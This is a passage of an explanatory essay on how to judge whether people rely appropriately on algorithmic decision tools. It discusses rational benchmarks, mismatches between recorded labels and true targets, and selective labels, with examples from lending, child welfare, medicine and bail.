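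The reanalysis shows that people would have done better still under almost all conditions by always following the tool, which is the rational baseline here. The rational benchmark was only slightly higher than this baseline. People knew very little that could have improved on the tool's answers, so Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and the tool could do better together.

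This experiment also reveals a weakness in the two losses. Because they are divided by Δ, an ordinary shortfall becomes an enormous loss when Δ is very small. If only 1 point had been attainable in the loan example, the same 12-point shortfall would have given a total loss of 12. When Δ is zero, neither loss is defined. An evaluator should therefore report the shortfall in points as well.

Guo and colleagues also found that people who saw the tool's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap explanation, but a similar reliance loss. They suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell which reviews the tool judged better than they did. It isn't obvious how, because the figure was the same for every review.

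The second experiment was a better test of teamwork. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and a tool about as accurate as the participants. People using the tool did better than people alone or the tool alone. Adding explanations brought no detectable further improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance, because explanations raised people's accuracy when the tool was right and lowered it when the tool was wrong.

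Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the tool too often, but find that this lowered their scores very little. Almost all of the gap between their performance and the benchmark was discrimination loss, meaning that they followed the tool on the wrong questions. Following the tool slightly too often can have little effect on the score when the person and the tool are about equally likely to be right in cases near the ideal cut-off. Telling these participants to trust the tool less would probably have achieved little. Guo and colleagues suggest giving people explanations that show when the tool is likely to fail.

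The third experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), showed some participants the tool's prediction with the defendant's profile and asked others to make their own prediction first. The two groups had similar accuracy, but their baselines and benchmarks differed. Guo and colleagues find that, relative to these, the people who predicted first did better, with lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. This suggests that asking first may help people follow the tool about as often as they should without helping them choose the right cases. I would not put much weight on this result, because an appendix that repeats the analysis with a different method describes the opposite effect on reliance loss.

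Participants in this experiment gave both a probability of re-arrest and a yes-or-no answer, and Guo and colleagues conclude that people were better at giving probabilities. Their scoring rule explains at least some of the difference. Each answer scores 1 minus the squared error, so someone who knows nothing and always answers 50% scores 0.75, while someone who guesses yes or no at random scores 0.5 on average. Someone giving yes-or-no answers would have to be right more than 75% of the time to beat the person who always answers 50%.

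### How the benchmark can overfit

In the loan example, the evaluator could count how often the tool was right for each type of customer. Most real cases don't fall into such clear groups. If every case is different and the evaluator treats each as its own group, the best choice is whichever answer turned out to be right. The benchmark for the 200 disagreements then rises from 70% to 100%, and the evaluator is again scoring people by hindsight.

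*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows how far such a benchmark can exceed what a real method achieves. On 952 test items, the majority answer of the human participants was right 49.9% of the time and the AI's answer 68.9%. Always choosing the right answer when the two differed would have scored 77.8%, but an actual method for combining them reached only 69.3%.

The gap between the AI and the perfect chooser comes from 85 items that only the humans got right. These were hard to spot in advance because the AI's average confidence was 0.65 on them, compared with 0.52 on the items that both got wrong. A rule that gave people the questions on which the AI was least confident would tend to start with ones that the people also got wrong.

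Guo and colleagues recognise this problem and treat the hindsight figure as an upper bound. To get a lower bound, they cluster similar cases and find the best choice for each group. They then test the result on held-out data, which limits how fine the groups can be. The rational decision-maker could use the same groups, so this method shouldn't overstate what was achievable, apart from sampling error.

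Their main results use the upper bound, and they report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions. The upper bound is convincing by itself for Lai and Tan's experiment, because even a benchmark that was probably too high left little room for improvement. The lower bound matters more for Bansal and colleagues' experiment, because overfitting could have created the large gap.

The lower bound may understate the best achievable score, because the algorithm may miss a distinction that people can see. For example, a loan officer who recognises a type of risky business that the clusters don't separate could score above the bound.

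### What people could have known

The benchmark assumes a rational decision-maker who knows from the start how often the tool is right for each type of customer. A loan officer in her first week doesn't know these rates, and the evaluator learns them only from the outcomes afterwards. The benchmark therefore describes what someone who knew the rates could have achieved, and that may require much more knowledge than the officer could have had at the time.

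*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people change their beliefs after AI recommendations, makes a more general objection. If people don't know the data-generating process (DGP), meaning whatever produces the outcomes and the advice, there is no single rational response to a recommendation unless the researcher makes further assumptions about how they understand that process. People often don't know it, since many tools give terse messages such as "engine service required" with no indication of certainty.

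I think this makes the framework better suited to diagnosing a whole workflow than to grading an employee. A large discrimination loss shows that telling the cases apart would have helped, but the remedy might be to give staff information they never had.

### Answers that neither side proposed

The rational decision-maker can only choose between the person's answer and the tool's. For yes-or-no questions, no other choice is possible. But the valuer who moved from £300,000 to £340,000 when the software said £400,000 chose neither figure. If the house then sells for £345,000, her estimate beats the "rational" benchmark, which could only pick £300,000 or £400,000. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover such decisions. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that even on multiple-choice questions, a person and an AI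 can together settle on an answer that neither gave at first.

In their 2025 paper, Guo and colleagues removed the restriction. Their rational decision-maker now uses all the available information to choose any permitted action, and they measure how much a new piece of information could improve on decisions that someone already makes:

> added value of information = best expected payoff using the decisions and the information − best expected payoff using the decisions alone

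Two models can be used to estimate how much value additional information offers beyond the decisions already made. One predicts outcomes from the decisions alone, and the other predicts them from the decisions and the additional information. Each model's predictions determine the best action, and the difference in average payoff is the information's added value. Testing the models on separate data is recommended to avoid overfitting.

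Always following the tool would give 840 right answers across the 1,000 loan applications. Also knowing the person's first judgement does not raise that total, because when the two disagree, the tool is still more likely to be right on average (assuming it doesn't matter which of them said yes). If the decision-maker also knows whether the customer is new, the total rises to 860. The person's judgement therefore helps only if the decision-maker knows when to use it.

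This approach can also help in choosing a tool. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that the value of assistance usually depends on the AI's and the human's information combined, rather than on the AI's information alone. A less accurate tool could be the better purchase if it catches the mistakes that staff tend to make. Guo and colleagues tested this in an online experiment and found that people's decisions improved more with a model that had more information they lacked. They also adapted SHAP, a popular method for showing how each feature of a case affects a prediction, to highlight information missing from people's own judgements. Adding this version to a standard SHAP explanation reduced errors more than the standard explanation alone.

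Few researchers seem to have adopted the 2024 definition so far. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends the definition's benchmark for judging whether a person and a model could do better together. But all 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used one of the three outcome-based views, and the review cites the framework only in a suggestion for future research.

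Even the newer version calculates payoffs from the recorded label. In the re-arrest experiment, the rational decision-maker predicts re-arrest as well as possible. If the real question is whether a defendant will commit another crime, a person could answer it well and still have a large discrimination loss.

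## When the recorded label is not what the decision-maker is judging

The gap between crime and re-arrest is typical of the mismatches on which Guerdan and colleagues built their 2022 argument against the usual scoring of reliance. The argument runs as follows:

1. A tool predicts an outcome that already exists in somebody's records, such as loan default, re-arrest or placement in foster care.
2. The person using the tool is judging something broader that no record contains, such as creditworthiness, risk to society or serious abuse.
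3. Researchers call the advice correct when it matches the recorded outcome, and then grade the person accordingly.
4. A person who overrides the tool and is right about the broader question can therefore lose marks for under-reliance.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and there is good evidence for the third. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 experiments on decisions made with predictive tools and found that 66 treated the label and the target as the same thing. This is harmless in some tasks, such as counting jellybeans.

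The argument relies mostly on the second premise, and whether that premise holds depends on the job. It fails for the loan officer if her manager is right that she should only be predicting default. Even where it holds, the conclusion is only that a correct override *can* count as under-reliance. How often this happens depends on how far, and in which cases, the label departs from the target.

Here, "outcome measurement error" means a systematic difference between label and target, as it does in the 2023 paper. The 2022 paper uses the term more broadly, also to cover outcomes that exist only for some cases and the effects of past decisions on outcomes.

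### The seven regions

Guerdan and colleagues draw three overlapping circles, which form seven regions. The circles contain cases where the person acted (D), where the label is positive (Y) and where the target is positive (Y*). The table below applies these regions to the child welfare hotline, with removal by a court as Y and serious abuse or neglect as Y*. The last two columns count a decision as right if the screener investigated and the outcome occurred, or closed the report and the outcome did not occur.

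| Region | Investigated (D) | Removed (Y) | Abuse or neglect (Y*) | Decision judged by Y | Decision judged by Y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | No | No | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| R2 | No | Yes | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |
| R3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Right | Right |
| R4 | Yes | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| R6 | Yes | Yes | No | Right | Wrong |
| R5 or R7: label only | No | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| R5 or R7: decision only | Yes | No | No | Wrong | Wrong |

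Guerdan and colleagues single out R4 as the region where a correct decision may count as under-reliance. There, the screener investigates real abuse, but no removal follows. A correct decision can also count as under-reliance in the label-only region, where she closes the report on a safe child and a court removes the child anyway. The shopkeeper who defaulted after a flood is another example from that region. In R1 and R6, the screener is wrong about the child, but her decision counts as correct because it matches the label.

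An evaluator who has only D and Y cannot tell which region a case falls in, because every combination of their values could come from a right decision or a wrong one.

The diagram also has no circle for the tool's advice, so a region alone does not show whether anyone relied on the tool. An R4 decision is an override only if the tool advised against investigating. Guerdan and colleagues seem to get this wrong when they discuss R6, where they suggest that evaluators may see over-reliance if the tool gave a low score and the person acted anyway. But that person overrode the tool and was right according to the label, so the usual scoring would count the decision as a good override.

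### Failures of prediction and failures of measurement

Suppose a family has just moved to the county. The tool has few records to go on and gives a low score, the screener investigates anyway, and a court removes the child a year later. The tool failed to predict removal, which is its recorded label. Now suppose another family gets a low score, the screener investigates, and no removal follows, although the parents are seriously neglecting the child. The tool's prediction was correct, but removal was a poor measure of neglect. The screener was right about both families, but the usual scoring gives her credit only for the first.

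Guerdan and colleagues express this difference by splitting a tool into two parts. The measurement model, F_m, estimates Y* from the organisation's records. The prediction model, F_p, then estimates the result for a new case. Developers often leave F_m unstated and assume that Y* equals Y. When they report accuracy on new cases, they are testing only F_p.

More data or a better algorithm can reduce prediction failures, but neither helps when the label is wrong. Developers can't learn the right measurement model from the data, because nobody has recorded the target, Y*, so they have to make assumptions. Latent class analysis, an established method, infers the target from several imperfect outcomes by assuming that these are unrelated once the target is known. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova have proposed using experts' own decisions as the label wherever the experts would probably agree,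 and the recorded outcome elsewhere. That may be a sensible way to build a tool, but it would be a poor way to grade the experts, since any bias they all shared would count as correct.

People may override an algorithm because the recorded label mismeasures what they are judging, or because they dislike algorithms in general, and the override looks the same in the data either way. In 2023, Guerdan and colleagues reported that no experiment with human participants had yet examined how to tell these two reasons apart.

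### Judges and young defendants

In July 2002, Virginia's courts began using a risk score statewide when sentencing people for drug, theft or fraud felonies. It applied to those who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's guidelines recommended jail or prison. The score estimates the risk of another felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more previous adult incarcerations add only 9. Defendants who score below a cut-off get a recommendation for diversion, meaning probation or another lighter punishment.

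Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges paid attention to a risk assessment tool's recommendations but followed only 44% of its recommendations for diversion. Age explained part of the pattern. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same risk score and guideline sentence, whether or not the tool recommended diversion.

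Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the judges departed from the official risk score because they knew more about who would reoffend. They used machine learning to build a second risk score from the sentencing records, and found no evidence that it explained the departures. This doesn't rule out better information, because the second score could not capture anything a judge noticed in court. But courts have long treated young people as less to blame for what they do, and several states have written special leniency for young adults into law. Stevenson and Doleac think it unlikely that the judges were just making prediction errors.

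The leniency made a large difference. After Virginia introduced the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with 15 points in a simulation where judges always followed the tool. The relative increase in sentence length was about 12% in reality and either 45% or 53% in the simulation (the working paper gives both figures). In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also report a drawback of the judges' discretion, because strict adherence would have meant less incarceration overall. They describe the departures more cautiously than in the working paper, as "suggestive of alternative objectives".

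Not every departure reflects a considered view of what the score measures. Most sentences come from plea deals, so prosecutors also helped shape them. In one survey, 38% of Virginia judges said they relied primarily on their own experience, and another judge told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics." The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29% of the state's judges were "very familiar" with their risk tool. A judge who doesn't know how much age contributes to a high score may take the score as a sign of bad character and punish a defendant more for being young.

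Guerdan and colleagues explain leniency towards the young as a gap between re-arrest and "risk to society", which they take to include culpability. This stretches the idea of risk, because a judge can accept that a 20-year-old will probably reoffend and still think prison is the wrong sentence. A perfect record of every crime would correct for undetected crimes and wrongful arrests, but it would not settle that disagreement. Researchers call a consideration that the tool leaves out an "omitted payoff". In Guo and colleagues' framework, the remedy would be to change the payoffs so that they count jailing a young person as a harm in itself.

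### Medical cost and medical need

Judges in Virginia often departed from the tool, but in the best-known case of a wrong label in medicine, doctors did little to correct for it.

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Commercial algorithms help choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

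The algorithm was meant to find patients with complex health needs, but it predicted their medical costs. It predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8.

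Health systems spend about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers such as transport and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Because of this gap in spending, an algorithm that predicts cost accurately will underestimate Black patients' needs. In a simulation that removed the gap in health between Black and White patients with equal scores, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

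The manufacturer had sensible reasons for choosing cost. Sicker patients cost more on average, the programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues did not score the doctors' reliance, but scoring it by cost would reward doctors for repeating the algorithm's mistake. Suppose a doctor enrols a patient who has a low score and several poorly treated illnesses. If the patient goes on receiving little care, costs stay low and the doctor's decision looks like under-reliance, as in R4. If the doctor instead follows the score and leaves the patient out, the decision counts as right, as in R1.

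Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score. Even the small correction is doubtful, since the reported p-value for the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% is 0.83.

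Changing the label helped far more. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

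### Rescoring the 200 disagreements

By the recorded label, the invented person from the earlier sections got 116 of the 200 disagreements with the tool right, and would have got 120 right by always following it. Now suppose someone discovers the true value of Y* in every case and finds that the label was wrong in:

- 6 of the 60 switches scored as right
- 36 of the 60 overrides scored as under-reliance
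- 4 of the 56 overrides scored as right
- 2 of the 24 switches scored as wrong

These numbers are invented too. They give a new table:

| Who was right, judged by Y* | Disagreements | Person switched to the tool | Person kept their own view |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The tool | 84 | 56 | 28 |
| The person | 116 | 28 | 88 |
| Total | 200 | 84 | 116 |

Of the 60 switches first counted as right, 54 are still right, and two first counted as wrong are now right, which makes 56. RAIR is now 56 ÷ 84, or 0.67, and RSR is 88 ÷ 116, or 0.76. The person's score on the disagreements rises from 58% to 72%, while the score from always following the tool falls from 60% to 42%. The person now meets Schemmer and colleagues' standard for appropriate reliance without having changed any decisions.

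The tool was still worth having, because without it the person would have been right in only 58% of these cases. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) shows in a theoretical model that people can also benefit from a tool that narrows their options even when its preferences differ from theirs.

Most of the change comes from the 36 mislabelled overrides. If the same 48 errors had been spread evenly over all 200 cases, the person would have scored about 54% and the tool about 55%. Knowing that a quarter of the labels are wrong is therefore not much use without also knowing which labels are wrong.

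Better labels can also make overrides look worse. Suppose a judge releases defendants whom the tool rated as high risk. A release counts as a good override if no arrest follows, but some of the defendants who weren't arrested may have committed crimes that the police never detected. If we swap two of the figures above to illustrate this, the label is wrong in 36 of the 56 overrides scored as right and only 4 of the 60 scored as under-reliance.

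| Measure | By the recorded label | By Y* | By Y* in the mirror case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RAIR | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| RSR | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Person's score | 58% | 72% | 40% |
| Score from always following the tool | 60% | 42% | 74% |
| Score from never following the tool | 40% | 58% | 26% |

In the mirror case, RAIR and RSR add up to 0.84, so the person did worse than someone switching at random. An evaluator with only the recorded labels would see the same 58% in both cases.

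### Checking a label

Y* is not recorded, so nobody can compare Y with it directly. There are several other ways to find out whether a label is good enough, and they work best together.

The broadest way to check a recorded label is to examine its construct validity, which is how well it captures the idea it stands for. A valid label covers the whole idea, agrees with other measures of the same idea, and is distinct from measures of different ones. Reliability also matters, especially when the labels are human ratings, because another rater may give a different answer.

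Another check is to train a tool on one outcome and test it on others that experts also consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call this outcome cross-validation. A child welfare agency could test a model that predicts removals from the home against hospital admissions or confirmed allegations of abuse. Obermeyer and colleagues similarly trained three models, each on a different label. The table shows what share of each outcome belonged to the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk, and how many of those patients were Black.

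| Label used for training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues judged that all three models predicted every outcome reasonably well. But the choice of label almost doubled the share of Black patients, a difference that the first three columns don't show. The test should therefore compare groups as well as averages. It can also fail if the outcomes share a flaw. For example, re-arrest and reconviction may agree closely because both depend on the police catching someone.

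A sensitivity analysis shows how wrong the labels would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell developed one for claims about the fairness of algorithms, and the same reasoning applies to reliance. By the recorded label, always following the tool scores 120 and the invented person scores 116. If the label is wrong in two of the 60 overrides scored as under-reliance, they tie at 118, and if it is wrong in three, the person leads by 119 to 117. An evaluator who isn't sure that at least 58 of those 60 labels are right should not tell this person to follow the tool more.

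The "oracle test", which Chouldechova and colleagues proposed in a 2018 study of child welfare screening, needs no data. People imagine a tool that predicts its label perfectly, then say what would still worry them. For example, a perfect predictor of medical costs would still give low scores to sick patients who receive little care, and a perfect predictor of reconviction would still give high scores to many young people whom judges consider less to blame. Since the imaginary tool makes no prediction errors, any remaining worries must concern the label or the use of the tool. The test can't show how serious they are, so it is most useful before the other checks, to suggest which outcomes and groups to examine.

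### When "I was judging something else" is an excuse

One objection is that anyone who disagrees with a tool can claim to have been judging something other than the recorded label. If people can choose their target after the fact, they can never be shown to be wrong. Such a claim can also hide prejudice or a habit of deciding similar cases differently.

In their Virginia study, Stevenson and Doleac found that among defendants in the highest risk category, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to grant diversion to Black defendants than to White defendants with similar risk scores and guideline sentences. Statistically, this disparity resembles the leniency towards young defendants, because both are systematic departures from the tool that its score doesn't explain. A judge could describe either as attention to something the tool leaves out.

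The difference is in which reasons courts accept. A judge can say openly that a defendant's youth reduces the blame, and an appeal court or a legislature can examine that reason. Nobody could openly defend giving a defendant a harsher sentence for being Black. The size and consistency of a pattern can show that judges are responding to something besides risk, but not whether they should.

A screener who says she is judging immediate danger rather than the risk of removal within two years should be able to say so before anyone knows the outcome, apply the same standard to similar families, and describe what would show that she was wrong. If her overrides do no better on emergency admissions in the following month than on removals within two years, her explanation becomes less convincing. But an organisation that has recorded only removals can't run that test, and shouldn't treat the lack of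 evidence as proof that she made a mistake.

### Who decides what the target is

Guerdan and colleagues do not settle whose target Y* is. Their 2022 paper describes it first as the outcome of interest to decision-makers and later as that of "the organization". The 2023 paper refers to "experts and policymakers". These parties may want different things, so whether an override is right can depend on whose target is used.

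Virginia's legislature wanted to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from prison to free beds for violent ones. The state's sentencing commission chose reconviction as the label and set the cut-off to select the lowest-risk 25% of defendants. But the guidelines remained voluntary. A judge who spared a high-scoring 20-year-old from prison was using discretion that the state had deliberately left to judges, so departing from the recommendation was not in itself an error. If the legislature had ordered judges to sentence on risk alone, the same decision would have been much harder to defend, at least as a use of the tool.

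Whoever is publicly answerable for the decision, such as a legislature, a court or the head of an agency, has a stronger claim to set the target than individual staff or a software company, and should preferably hear from the staff and the people affected first. Individual staff are poorly placed to set it because a family's treatment should not depend on which screener answers the phone. A software company has no obvious right to set it by picking whichever outcome is easiest to predict.

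A hospital may decide that its programme exists to save money, which would make some measure of cost a reasonable label, though Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that avoidable costs would suit such a programme better than total costs. But the hospital can't make cost an accurate measure of illness by declaring it one. If the people in charge have not agreed on a target, an evaluator can still score the same overrides against each candidate target for which there is usable evidence, and report every result, stating whose definition each one depends on.

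## When earlier decisions shape the outcomes on record

Even when an agency has agreed on its target and its records measure that target perfectly, the records can be a poor standard for judging decisions, because the decisions under review helped produce the recorded outcomes. A child may be unharmed because somebody investigated, and a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date.

Guerdan and colleagues (2023) show this in a causal diagram, where each arrow points from an influence to what it affects. Information in the files (X) and private information (Z) both influence the person's decision (D), while the tool has only X. In some tasks, another arrow runs from the decision to the target and its label. These tasks, which Guerdan and colleagues call decision-dependent, include bail, lending, medical treatment and child welfare. Counting jellybeans in a jar is decision-independent, because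 a participant's answer can't change how many there are.

Outcome measurement error can affect both kinds of task. Four other problems arise only when decisions influence outcomes:

| Problem | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention effect | The decision changes the outcome later used to judge it | An investigation brings a family help, which prevents harm |
| Selective labels | The outcome exists only for cases decided in a certain way | Nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have fled |
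| Selection bias | Past decisions favoured some kinds of case, which then dominate the outcome data | Judges rarely released people with long records, so a tool has few of their outcomes to learn from |
| Confounding | Something missing from the files influenced both the decision and the outcome | A judge detains a defendant who makes a credible threat in court |

None of the 72 experiments Guerdan and colleagues reviewed manipulated intervention effects, and most used tasks in which decisions and outcomes were unrelated. Private information gives the person who has it an advantage in those tasks, but in a decision-dependent task it also makes the evaluation harder, because the cases decided one way may differ from the rest in ways the files don't show.

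### Investigations that prevent harm

Suppose hotline workers investigate 100 families that the tool scored as low risk. Without an investigation, a child in 30 of these families would have come to serious harm. The investigations prevent 24 of those harms, so only six appear in the record.

| Without an investigation | With the investigation | Families | Override judged by the record |
|---|---|---:|---|
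| No harm | No harm | 70 | Needless |
| Harm | No harm | 24 | Needless |
| Harm | Harm | 6 | Justified |

An evaluator who relies on the record will conclude that 94 of the 100 overrides were needless, when only 70 were. The evaluator will also credit the workers for the six investigations that failed to protect a child and fault them for the 24 that succeeded. If a less effective office had investigated the same families and prevented only ten harms, its record would show 20 harms and 80 apparently needless overrides, so it would seem to have better judgement about when to override the tool.

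The same mistake makes the tool look more accurate than it is, because 94 of its 100 low scores appear to be right. If its developers retrain it on these records, it will predict a 6% risk of harm for such families, although their risk without an investigation is 30%. If workers followed the new scores and closed the reports, 30 children in every 100 families would come to harm. According to Guerdan and colleagues, Coston and others showed in 2020 that models trained and tested on ordinary records underestimate risk in this way, especially for high-risk people who would benefit most from help.

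A different label could produce the opposite error. If the label is removal by a court, an investigation may make a positive label more likely, because its findings can lead to a court case. An override that starts an investigation would then help cause the outcome that seems to justify it.

Before choosing a remedy, an agency has to decide which risk it needs to estimate. An agency offering help, such as tutoring or family support, needs to know the risk without that help, while one granting an opportunity, such as a loan or release before trial, needs to know the risk if the person receives it. Ordinary records show only what happened under the mix of decisions staff made at the time.

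### Defendants whose outcomes nobody sees

The record in the last example at least contained an outcome for every family. In bail cases, many outcomes are missing altogether.

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files. Judges release 600 of them, and the police re-arrest 60, or 10%. The judges detain the other 400, of whom 120, or 30%, would have been re-arrested if released. A tool trained on the released defendants gives all 1,000 a risk of 10% and recommends release, so the 400 detentions are overrides.

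An evaluator who assumes that none of the detained defendants would have been re-arrested will call all 400 detentions needless. A more careful evaluator may apply the 10% rate to them, expect 40 re-arrests, and call 360 detentions needless. The true number is 280, because 120 of the defendants would have been re-arrested. That is still a lot of people to jail needlessly, and a critic could reasonably say that a 30% risk doesn't justify detention. But the judges prevented three times as many re-arrests as the careful evaluator estimated.

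The 10% rate would have been about right if the judges had picked the 400 at random. In this example, they responded to something outside the files that also predicted re-arrest, which is called confounding. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such information leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. The judges might instead have responded to something irrelevant, such as a defendant's clothes, and the records would look the same. Without further assumptions, the number of needless detentions could be anything from 0 to 400.

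This is a serious problem for RAIR and RSR, which require knowing the right answer in every disagreement. Bail records can show it when a judge releases someone the tool would have detained, but not when a judge detains someone the tool would have released. An evaluator who drops the cases without outcomes will therefore grade judges only on their lenient overrides.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering the same problem when, as a graduate student, he advised a company that made very small loans. Repayment data showed which decision was right when a loan officer had approved an applicant the model would have refused, but there was no loan to check when the officer had refused an applicant the model would have approved.

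### Estimates from similar cases

One remedy is to estimate the missing outcomes from similar cases that received the other decision. Coston and colleagues' counterfactual evaluation compares a tool's predictions with what would have happened if every case had received the same decision, such as leaving the family alone. It uses doubly robust estimation, which combines a model of how staff decide with a model of the outcomes, so the estimate can still be sound if one of the models is wrong.

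An evaluator might compare the 100 investigated families with 200 families who had similar files but whose reports the workers closed. If a child came to harm in 60 of those 200 families, she would correctly estimate that a child would have come to harm in 30 of the investigated families without help.

But suppose the workers chose which families to investigate partly because of what callers told them. The families they left alone would then tend to be safer than one would expect from their files, and perhaps a child would come to harm in only ten of those 200 families. The evaluator would expect harm in five of the 100 investigated families, find it in six, and conclude that the investigations had prevented no harm.

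The method therefore assumes that the files contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues note that conventional causal methods can't fully correct for intervention effects or selective labels when this assumption fails. A second method by Coston and others covers the special case where the missing information is available when developers build the tool but not when staff use it. This would help, for example, if a county had coded its old call notes but couldn't feed new ones into the model in time.

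The evaluator also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of receiving either decision. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is unreasonable when experts' decisions determine which outcomes are observed. If all judges detain a certain kind of defendant, there are no similar released defendants to learn from, however large the dataset.

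More recent work lets researchers report a range when they can't defend these assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives limits on the possible answers when judges see more than the algorithm does. To get a single estimate, it has to assume overlap and also that, among cases with the same recorded details, whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what the outcome would have been.

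### Comparing lenient and strict judges

In 2017, Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which avoids guessing what detained defendants would have done. It relies on some judges releasing more people than others.

Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 200 fail to appear in court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 160 fail to appear. To test a tool, the evaluator has it pick the riskiest 100 of the lenient judge's 900 releases to detain. If 70 of those 100 failed to appear, 130 failures remain among 800 releases. The tool has done better than the strict judge at the same release rate, and every outcome in the calculation is on record.

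This works only if the two judges hear similar mixes of cases, as they would if courts assigned cases roughly at random. It also can't show what would happen at release rates above the lenient judge's. The 100 defendants she detained stay in jail throughout the exercise, so it never tests the tool on them. If she was unusually good at spotting people who would flee, the tool's results benefit from her judgement.

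*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and offers a more formal approach that uses the assignment of cases to decision-makers as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the outcome only by changing the decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, also use natural variation between judges, but to measure whether overriding an algorithm makes decisions more accurate.

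### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), the best-known study to compare lenient and strict judges, used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained an algorithm on details available to the judges, such as the current charge and past record, and tested it on cases they had held back. The algorithm predicted failure to appear, because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight.

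The algorithm predicted that 62.6% of the riskiest 1% of defendants would fail to appear in court, yet judges released nearly half of this group. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear. The judges may have known the risk was high and released the defendants anyway, so these figures alone don't prove that they misjudged it.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by comparing judges with different levels of leniency. If strict judges simply tolerate less risk, the extra people they detain should be the riskiest ones whom lenient judges release. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have drawn all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third came from that group. Overall, the stricter judges detained 13 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and had 18.7% fewer failures to appear. Detaining people in order of predicted risk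 would have achieved the same reduction by detaining 6.3 percentage points more defendants.

The more famous results come from a simulation that re-ranks all the defendants by predicted risk. With the same number of releases, failures to appear would fall by 24.7%. Alternatively, the courts could jail 41.8% fewer people without any increase in failures. (The abstract gives 24.8% and 42.0%.)

These figures are less secure than the comparison between judges, because re-ranking means releasing people whom judges had detained. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records. The earlier example did the same when it applied the 10% rate to the 400 detained defendants, which predicted 40 re-arrests when releasing them would have led to 120. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that any such bias is probably small, partly because their results were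 similar even under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges could see. They also found a similar pattern in national data on 151,461 felony defendants.

Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether their algorithm did better only by worsening outcomes that its label leaves out. It might have reduced failures to appear by jailing more Black and Hispanic defendants, or by releasing people likely to appear in court but also likely to commit violence. They found that re-ranking defendants could reduce jailing, failures to appear and racial disparities at the same time, and that it reduced every category of crime. An algorithm trained to predict violent crime could cut murders, rapes and robberies by 57.3% without detaining more people.

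This is a good test for any goal that appears in the data. It can't rule out the influence of goals missing from the data, such as a judge's wish to avoid jailing somebody who is caring for young children. New York law didn't allow judges to weigh such concerns, but they may have done so anyway.

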